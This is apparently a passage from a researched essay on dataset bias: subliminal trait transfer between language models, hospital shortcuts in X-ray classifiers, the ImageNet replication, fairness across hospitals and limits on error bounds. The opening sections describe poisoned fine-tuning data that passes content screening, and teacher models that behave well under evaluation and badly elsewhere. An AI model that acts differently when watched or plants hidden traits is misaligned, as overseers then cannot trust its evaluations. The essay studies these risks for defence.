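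Ordinary prose seems to carry a bias between different models more easily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a report from November 2025, describes how one model's answers to open-ended questions passed on a liking for particular places, people and institutions to models from other families, even after heavy filtering for any mention of them. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, and that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading it. If so, this is a different phenomenon from the one in the owl experiment, because the prose did contain the bias, in a form too subtle for the filter. The difference wouldn't help a developer who relied on that filter, but a better filter might work on the prose and probably wouldn't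 work on the numbers.

### Is it an artifact of the fine-tuning method?

The most direct challenge came in June 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of adjusting a whole table of weights, W₀, the developer freezes it and trains a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

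Here B and A are two thin tables, r (the rank) is their width, and α controls the size of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

With Qwen2.5 and a teacher prompted to love cats, students named cats in 9.5% of answers before training. After training, they did so in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, did not transfer the preference. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The rank-8 student's rate fell from 39.0% to 1.0% when the researchers replaced the prompt used in training, which introduces the model as Qwen, with one that introduces it as ChatGPT. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit anything.

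Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison in November and traced the rise and fall to a flaw in the original design. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank. This rate sets the size of each training step, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

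LoRA is therefore not the cause, though it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The rest of the criticism is stronger. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same system prompt as in training, so they did not test the finding that changing the prompt can remove the effect. They also reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which measures how strong the effect can be, not how strong it will be in a typical training run. On the other hand, 500,000 short lists of numbers is not much data for a modern language model.

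### A bias in the frequencies

Repeating the same examples passed on the preference less effectively than adding new ones. In Feng and colleagues' tests, higher-rank students trained on 10,000 examples 40 times acquired less of the preference than students trained on 25,800 examples twice. A student can memorise a small set of lists, but with enough different lists it becomes easier to learn what they have in common.

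Part of the signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The order of the numbers no longer meant anything, yet in one family of models the new lists kept 40–92% of the original transfer. In another family they kept only 5–36%, and earlier studies of chatbots had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. In those models, the signal must depend more on context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how one of the earlier studies traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Ignoring those positions in training mostly removed the transfer.

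This kind of bias can arise without a teacher. In preliminary work, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers in a uniformly random set to leave out of the training loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different starting weights, so nobody could draw up a general list of suspicious numbers.

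A bias can be invisible in each example and still obvious in the whole dataset. Feng and colleagues point out that a prompted teacher's output is, on average, more likely with the prompt than without it. An auditor who had the teacher's base model could measure this for each example x:

evidence(x) = log p(x | owl prompt) − log p(x | no prompt)

As an invented example, suppose the evidence averages 0.02 per list and typically varies by 0.2 from one list to the next. A single list is then almost useless as evidence, because the random variation is ten times as large as the signal. Over 10,000 lists, the signal adds up to 200. The random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of lists, to 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the signal is now ten times as large as the variation.

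*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* warns that standard auditing of the input data would miss the hidden signal. That seems right for audits that read examples one at a time, but too pessimistic about tests on a whole dataset. But my owl test requires the auditor to think of owls first. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its data by searching for a prompt. The paper's own method does not use the data and identifies the trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights.

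### Screening and records of origin

Screening examples individually is still worthwhile, because it removes wrong answers, private information and openly harmful text. It can't guarantee that what remains is harmless, particularly if someone is trying to get past it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that deliberately prepared training data can pass content screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more potent. A verdict on one batch of data may therefore not hold once a developer mixes it with others or uses a different training method. The same lists of numbers had almost no effect under full fine-tuning and a large one at rank 1.

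Records of where the data came from supply information that the text lacks. For synthetic data, a useful record would include the teacher model, its base model, the system prompt, any earlier fine-tuning and the filters. A developer could then tell whether the teacher and student share a base model, which is when transfer is strongest, and choose an unrelated teacher if the trait would be dangerous. The developer could also run the base model on the same requests without the special prompt or fine-tuning to get a clean dataset for comparison. If the teacher later turned out to have a fault, the developer could use the record to find everything it had written.

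None of this helps if nobody notices the fault. Cloud and colleagues are especially concerned about teachers that behave well under evaluation and badly elsewhere, because such a teacher's record would show no fault. Much of the web also comes with no record, so a developer who trains on AI-generated web pages usually can't find out which model wrote them or what its prompt was.

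## How do biased training sets fail on new data, and does better data cure it?

A bias that nobody finds in the training data can still become obvious when the model runs on data from another source. The best-documented cases come from medicine, because many hospitals take the same kinds of scan and some have released large collections, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's scans and test it on another's.

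### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and kept the Indiana scans for external testing. These are the AUCs on scans the networks had not trained on (0.5 is guessing):

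| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana data, but those data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

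The odd figure is 0.931. The network trained on both hospitals scored higher on the mixture than on either half of it. This was possible because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan therefore does well on the mixture:

AUC = ½ × (share of pneumonia scans from Mount Sinai + share of other scans from the NIH)

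That is roughly ½ × (92% + 80%) = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. Within one hospital the rule is useless because it gives every scan the same rank. A developer who pooled the two collections and tested on a random held-out part would have reported 0.931 and had no reason to suspect a problem.

A network trained to recognise which hospital a scan came from made 14 mistakes on 30,450 scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. In NIH scans divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with 95% certainty.

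To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
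| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced network had the worst internal score of the five (third column), but it was the only one whose internal score was close to its Indiana score. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so the differences among them could be due to chance. The gaps between the last two columns for the four unbalanced networks are too large to be due to chance.

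Using scans from only one hospital would not necessarily have avoided this kind of bias. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable scans came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 cases, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's scans with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

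### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Scans of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and scans of uninfected patients from another. Every difference between the sources then matched the label, as the weather did in the tank story.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 scans from the NIH. They made a second dataset from two Spanish collections, which seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because they came from the same region and research team. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When tested on the other dataset instead of their own, networks trained on the first dataset fell from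 an AUC of 0.992 to 0.76, and those trained on the second fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more.

The researchers checked other explanations. Simpler networks transferred no better, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

They also edited images to find out which features the networks relied on. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's scans. The network's estimate that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a bigger effect when swapped. The infected patient's estimate fell only from above 99.99% to about 99%, so the network also relied on other features of that scan,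 some of which may have been genuine signs of disease.

Removing the markers does not solve the problem. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that blacking out everything except the lungs did not change accuracy, and the networks still recognised the source, apparently from the overall pixel values. With the same masking and a realistic dataset from a single source, the networks detected fewer than 70% of infections.

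An external test can also overestimate performance. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and position and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If any of these is linked to COVID-19 in the same way in both datasets, relying on it would raise a network's external score without any evidence from the lungs. Some of the external score of 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected the disease.

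### Collecting ImageNet again

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep everything the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images following ImageNet's original method. They searched the same photo website for pictures from a similar period and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions for choosing the correctly labelled ones. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

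The researchers divided the drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = overuse of the old test set + difference between the collections + chance

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop in accuracy. Each point that models gained on the old test set came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the popular explanation that researchers had overused the old test images by spending years adjusting their models to score well on them. Overuse would have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two collections of images.

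A simple model fits this pattern. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that each classifier has a skill s. On certain assumptions,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The best classifier's drop implies a fall of 0.36. Applying that figure to the others predicts their new scores to within two points:

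| Classifier | Old images | New images | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (the best on the old images) | 82.9% | 72.2% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.3% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who agreed with its label, then chose new images with roughly the same spread of agreement as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this step was flawed because only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured agreement depended partly on chance.

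They explain the flaw with coins. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and, to match the trick coins, picks the fair coins that landed heads each time. The chosen coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips. ImageNet's creators had already discarded most of the doubtful images, whereas the new candidate pool was full of them. In the same way as the fair coins, some of these doubtful images got ten favourable judgements by luck and entered the new test set as clear ones.

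When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. Most of the apparent failure therefore occurred because the new test was harder. The same error can affect any attempt to match two datasets on an imprecisely measured attribute.

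How people choose the images still affects accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same pool as the matched set. On the one with the images that workers agreed about most, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet, while on the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. All the images came from the same website, and the researchers had checked the labels in each set.

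### How often do models fail elsewhere?

Accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide to which model will do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera pictures. Models that did better on the original data also did better on the new data, in a close and regular relationship. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including a collection of tissue samples. Even when the relationship is close, accuracy can drop on new data. ImageNet classifiers kept their ranking almost perfectly, but all of them lost ten points or more.

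Recent medical evidence is mixed. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models still detected more than 85% of cases in most external tests, but their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) fell by up to 24%. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, found that most studies of kidney tumours still trained and tested their models at a single hospital. One model in that review was less accurate on images from scanners made by companies other than General Electric.

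Another 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*, covers systems that check the stomach for a common infection. Most were trained on high-quality images from advanced centres, and they do much worse in community clinics. But one system introduced in rural and regional centres detected the infection with 91.3% accuracy, though it was much less reliable for one precancerous change, at 63.4%.

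A model can also lose accuracy within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022.

Pretraining on broad data seems to help in some cases. In Ravuru and Srivastava's audit, RoBERTa, which had better pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer of the suspicious text patterns. However, the main COVID-19 and pneumonia networks learned shortcuts even though they had all trained on ImageNet first. These networks were small by current standards (the pneumonia network had about seven million weights), so their failure rate is a poor estimate for the largest models of 2026.

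In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern argues that dataset bias is real but exaggerated, that deployed systems ruined by it are hard to find, and that AI systems pursuing the wrong objective are a bigger danger. The X-ray studies partly support this. One simulated a screening programme and the other rebuilt published designs for an audit, so neither documents harm to patients. All of their networks also did better than guessing, unlike the one in the tank story.

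But a shortage of known failures is weak evidence if few people can notice them. Most clinics don't have a reliable second diagnosis to compare with every answer from the software. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness was being used to choose real patients, and researchers discovered its bias because they obtained both its scores and the medical records. The face classifiers in *Gender Shades* were also commercial products. These systems worked for many people and failed a particular group, which is harder to notice than failing for everyone. The cost algorithm also had the wrong objective, so the two dangers that Gwern contrasts can be the same one.

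### More data and more sources

More scans from the same hospitals would not have fixed the pneumonia detector, because they would have had the same link between hospital and diagnosis. A large training set did not protect the ImageNet classifiers either. They were trained on about 24 times as many images as the classifiers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures, but Recht and colleagues found no sign that they coped much better with newly collected images.

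Adding sources is more promising, but it can create a shortcut that none of the sources had. The hospital's identity could not help a network that trained only on Mount Sinai's scans, since it was the same for every scan. It became useful when Zech and colleagues added a hospital with a much lower pneumonia rate. Even so, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so the extra variety may have done some good despite the shortcut. (With so few cases there, this could be chance.)

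The remedy is to collect every kind of case from every source, as DeGrave and Janizek recommended in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek said there that better data had made a sizeable difference and new network designs had not. There is some evidence that careful collection works. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. That result covers only the shortcuts the researchers tested for. Likewise, equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals would not have removed the difference between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department.

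Developers can also add artificial examples to make the training data more varied. The 2025 radiology review describes a model whose AUC on external data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with the help of images from a generative network.

### Rebalancing and training for the worst subgroup

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Suppose for simplicity that there are 1,000 of each. The four subgroups then contain 950, 50, 50 and 950 photographs. Compare a rule that uses only the background with one that recognises the birds themselves but is wrong 10% of the time:

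| Rule | Error on all 2,000 photographs | Error with equal subgroups | Error in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Bird, imperfectly | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours classifying photographs by their background. Rebalancing removes the background rule's advantage by giving each subgroup equal total weight. The developer can either keep 50 photographs from each subgroup, which discards 90% of the data, or give each of the 100 exceptions 19 times the weight of an ordinary photograph.

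Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes the target of training instead:

minimise the largest of: average loss in subgroup 1, …, average loss in subgroup k

Training keeps shifting weight towards whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss. This differs from simple rebalancing when some subgroups are harder than others, because a hard subgroup keeps its extra weight even if it has plenty of examples.

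Both methods are weaker when exceptions are rare. A large network can use the background to classify the 1,900 ordinary photographs and memorise the other 100. Its training loss is then close to zero in every subgroup, however the developer weights them, but it will misclassify new exceptions. Delzer and Bender warn that a network can easily overfit a few minority examples, which therefore may not prevent a shortcut.

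Results on standard benchmarks are less impressive than the theory. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons of such methods have often been mixed, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well or better. In their own tests, which used few images and very strong shortcuts, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally beat Group DRO and another popular method based on subgroup labels.

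### Training on a selected subset

Developers who can't afford to train on everything may inadvertently change the balance when they choose a subset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied this on ten benchmarks with known shortcuts. They measured the bias of a subset by the largest value of

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a)

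for any label y and misleading feature a. In the simplified Waterbirds example, 95% of waterbirds but only 50% of all birds appear against water, so B is 1.9. With no association, it would be 1.

Random selection leaves this number roughly the same, but classifiers trained on very small random subsets of Waterbirds still became substantially less accurate on the subgroup they classified worst, while their average accuracy stayed high. A random tenth of the 2,000 photographs would contain only about five waterbirds on land.

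Other selection methods score each example for difficulty, then keep the hardest, the easiest or those in between. Some scores come from a model trained on the whole dataset. One counts how often the model classified an example correctly and then got it wrong later in training. On Waterbirds, ranking the photographs by this score picked out the exceptions with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. Keeping the easy examples can therefore remove most of the exceptions and make the shortcut stronger. Scores based on an example's distance from similar examples did little better than chance at finding exceptions in the more realistic datasets (5.2% against 5.0% in one collection of car images), so they are less likely to make the bias worse.

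Keeping the hardest examples can raise the share of exceptions without anybody having to label them. In some cases this produced less biased subsets, but training on them did not reliably produce classifiers that were better on the worst subgroup. One likely reason is that some examples are hard because of other problems, such as a blurred picture or a wrong label. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on different subsets, each containing 10% of the data, could have similar average accuracy but very different accuracy on the worst subgroup, so a developer who compares only averages could easily choose a bad subset.

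### Fairness at one hospital and the next

Even a remedy that works on the original data may fail on data from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston. They varied the diagnosis, the training method and the patient attribute to protect (age, race, sex, or sex and race together). They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a network missed an illness.

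With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Rebalancing reduced such gaps in some cases. Group DRO and a method called DANN could each close the age gap with little loss of overall accuracy. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, while training the first network to produce features that make this prediction fail.

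The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with better overall accuracy in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. For diagnoses of fluid around the lungs, fairness across age groups in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. For diagnoses of collapsed lungs, the correlation for fairness across groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

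A network that treats groups equally at one hospital can treat them unequally at another, because the change can affect some groups more than others. One network trained on scans from Stanford was about equally likely to declare a sick man or a sick woman healthy. On the Boston scans, that error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

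Yang and colleagues found that, across 42 tests, picking the network whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original site. DANN, which removes this information, also did best on average. However, when the networks predicted whether a scan was normal, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies.

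### What developers have to know first

All the networks in that study that aimed at fairness had a named attribute to work on, and the hospital had recorded it. Only two of the six X-ray collections included race. Most other remedies have a similar requirement:

| Remedy | How it works | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing or Group DRO | Gives more weight to rare or badly served subgroups | The subgroup of every training example |
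| DANN | Removes information about an attribute from the network's features | The attribute's value for each training example |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains only the last layer, on a small balanced set | Subgroup labels for that set |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Favours features that predict the label equally well in different settings | A division of the data into settings where the shortcut behaves differently |
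| Just Train Twice | Trains a weak model, then gives its mistakes more weight | No subgroup labels for training, but enough known exceptions to tune the method |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Makes small edits that change the network's answer, then trains on the edited images | The right answer for each edited image |

SpRAy can supply some of the missing subgroup labels, but not reliably. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need them, improved performance most consistently in Delzer and Bender's tests. However, someone still has to recognise when an edit to an image has changed a watermark rather than the disease, which is much harder if the shortcut is a faint trace left by the camera.

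Even developers who know the shortcut need enough exceptions to it to check their work. Each remedy has settings, such as how much extra weight to give certain examples, and developers normally choose them by testing on data they have set aside. If those data contain only ten waterbirds on land, one photograph changes the subgroup's accuracy by ten percentage points, and a setting may score best by luck. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made tuning unreliable. They also point out that the original tests of Group DRO and Just Train Twice used tuning data with plenty of exceptions, which developers with scarce and biased data do not have.

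## Why can no check on the training data guarantee results on new data?

A developer might hope to prevent such failures by checking the training data thoroughly before release. But no check can guarantee a model's accuracy in a new setting unless the developer also assumes something about that setting. The reason is logical, so better auditing tools won't remove it:

1. A check can use only the information the developer has. At best, this is the labelled training data and a large supply of new inputs without labels.
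2. The correct answers for the new inputs are not part of that information. Two situations can therefore match in every training example and every new input, yet differ in the correct answers.
3. A check that receives the same information gives the same verdict in both situations. (If it involves chance, it gives each verdict with the same probability.)
4. When the model's accuracy differs between the two situations, an estimate that is right for one is wrong for the other.

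In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) considered a developer with unlimited data, who knows exactly how often each input and label occur together in training, P(x, y), and how often each input occurs in the new setting, Q(x). The developer still doesn't know Q(y | x), the chance that an input x in the new setting has the label y. They proved that, without further assumptions, the developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if P(x, y) and Q(x) leave a single possibility for Q(y | x).

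Suppose the developer's information is consistent with two possibilities, Q₁ and Q₂, which give "yes" different probabilities for some inputs. A classifier that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under Q₁ than under Q₂, and "yes" wherever it is less likely, makes more mistakes under Q₁ than under Q₂, although the developer has the same information in both cases.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to make the point, and another classifier might be equally accurate in both cases. The argument also applies to every prediction from past cases, including a doctor's, so it is no special reason to distrust neural networks. It shows that a guarantee needs an assumption about the new labels, and the practical question is how well anyone can support that assumption.

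### The same scans with different error rates

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans, 600 of which show a shadow. A simple classifier reports illness whenever a scan shows a shadow, and it misclassifies 200 of the scans. A second hospital supplies 1,000 scans without diagnoses, and 360 of them show a shadow. How often will the classifier be wrong at the second hospital?

The developer could assume covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs has changed but each input has the same chance of each label as before, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A shadow then indicates illness in 75% of cases at both hospitals. This assumption also requires the training data to include every kind of new input.

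Alternatively, the developer could assume label shift, which means the mix of labels has changed but the inputs with a given label look the same as before, so Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Then, at both hospitals, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy patients have a shadow.

| | Original hospital | New hospital under covariate shift | New hospital under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, ill | 450 | 270 | 90 |
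| Shadow, healthy | 150 | 90 | 270 |
| No shadow, ill | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| No shadow, healthy | 350 | 560 | 630 |
| All scans with a shadow | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| Classifier's mistakes | 200 | 170 | 280 |

Either assumption lets the developer calculate the new error rate by reweighting the original scans:

covariate shift: new error = average over original scans of [Q(x)/P(x)] × mistake

label shift: new error = average over original scans of [Q(y)/P(y)] × mistake

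Here "mistake" is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under covariate shift, each scan with a shadow gets a weight of 360/600 = 0.6 and each scan without one gets 640/400 = 1.6. The weighted mistakes add up to 150 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.6 = 170.

Under label shift, the developer first finds the new illness rate, π. The share of scans with a shadow is 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π), and setting this equal to 0.36 gives π = 10%. Ill patients then get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8, so the weighted mistakes total 50 × 0.2 + 150 × 1.8 = 280.

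The error rate is therefore 17% or 28%, and no statistic computed from the 2,000 scans can determine which. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They also state that the two assumptions in their example give different error rates for every classifier, which is too strong. Their derivation has a sign error, and a classifier that misjudges both classes equally often can have the same error rate under both assumptions. Their conclusion still holds because it requires only one classifier for which the rates differ.

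Choosing between the assumptions requires knowledge of the hospitals. Label shift is plausible if the new hospital screens healthy people and the disease looks the same everywhere. Covariate shift is plausible if the label is a doctor's reading of the image and doctors at both hospitals follow the same rules. Both assumptions fail if the new hospital's scanner produces false shadows.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

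Reweighting can't help with a kind of input that never occurs in the training data. Suppose 20% of the new inputs are of this kind, and the model is 95% accurate on the rest. The familiar inputs contribute 0.8 × 95% = 76 percentage points to overall accuracy. The unfamiliar ones contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so overall accuracy lies between 76% and 96%.

A coverage check on the new inputs might reveal the unfamiliar 20%, but neither that check nor a larger training set that still lacks these cases can narrow the range. The developer can narrow it by drawing 100 of the unfamiliar inputs at random and having an expert label them, which gives the model's accuracy on that group to within about 10 points. That fixes overall accuracy to within about 2 points, provided the 95% is right.

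In practice, estimates of error rates made without labels are often good. Garg and colleagues proposed a method based on a network's confidence in its answers. If the network is wrong about 10% of held-out examples, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below. If 25% of new inputs fall below the same level, it estimates the new error rate at 25%.

With one kind of network, a version of this method was off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points when estimating accuracy on natural changes to ImageNet photographs. It was also tested on four datasets where the new images belonged to the same broad classes as the training images but to different subtypes, as if a network trained on some breeds of dog had to recognise others. There, its estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 points when the subtypes were familiar. The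 method assumes that a given level of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well on the new data as on the old. At the new hospital, it would give the same estimate whether the true error rate was 17% or 28%.

### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Instead of estimating the new error, a developer could try to prove that it stays below some limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known result of this kind. For any classifier h from a chosen class H, and ignoring sampling error,

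new error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ

"Training error" here means the error rate on the population that the training data came from. D measures how much the inputs have changed. Two classifiers in H may disagree with each other more often or less often on the new inputs than on the old ones, and D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. Measuring D requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the classifiers agree.

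The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one classifier in H achieves on the old and new data together:

λ = min over h in H of [old error of h + new error of h]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. Whenever h is wrong about a new input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. By the definition of D, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old inputs by at most D. They can disagree on an old input only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

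The hospital example shows how the terms behave. Let H contain four rules: report illness if there is a shadow, report illness if there isn't, report everyone ill, and report everyone healthy. Besides the two assumptions above, consider an extreme case where every new patient with a shadow is healthy and every other patient is ill:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Shadow means healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
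| Original error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| λ | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Bound on the new error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Actual new error | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The two terms that the developer can measure add up to 0.44 in every column, even where the classifier is wrong about every patient. Only λ differs between columns, and calculating it requires the new labels.

A developer might try to shrink the bound by reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs. Stavropoulos (2026) warns in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this can increase λ by any amount, and that the developer cannot observe the increase. The paper also proposes a different training objective that leads to a tighter bound with no separate term for training error, but this bound still includes λ.

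The bound can also be far too high, as it is for the first two columns. The problem is worse for flexible models. In the dataset-guessing experiments, a small language model could tell texts in C4 from texts in FineWeb with 88% accuracy. If H includes that classifier and one that always gives the same answer, D is at least 0.76, so the bound on the new error is above 76%. Yet a classifier trained to recognise recipes in one of these corpora might work well on the other.

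Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that a suitable assumption can support better guarantees even when the inputs have changed a lot. They assume that at least one of a known set of features gives the right answer in both settings and makes the new inputs resemble the old ones. The tank story can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose that the Army knew that either the weather or the shape of the vehicle was such a feature:

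- If the training photographs include tanks in sunshine, the weather gives wrong answers in training. The labelled training data are enough to rule it out.
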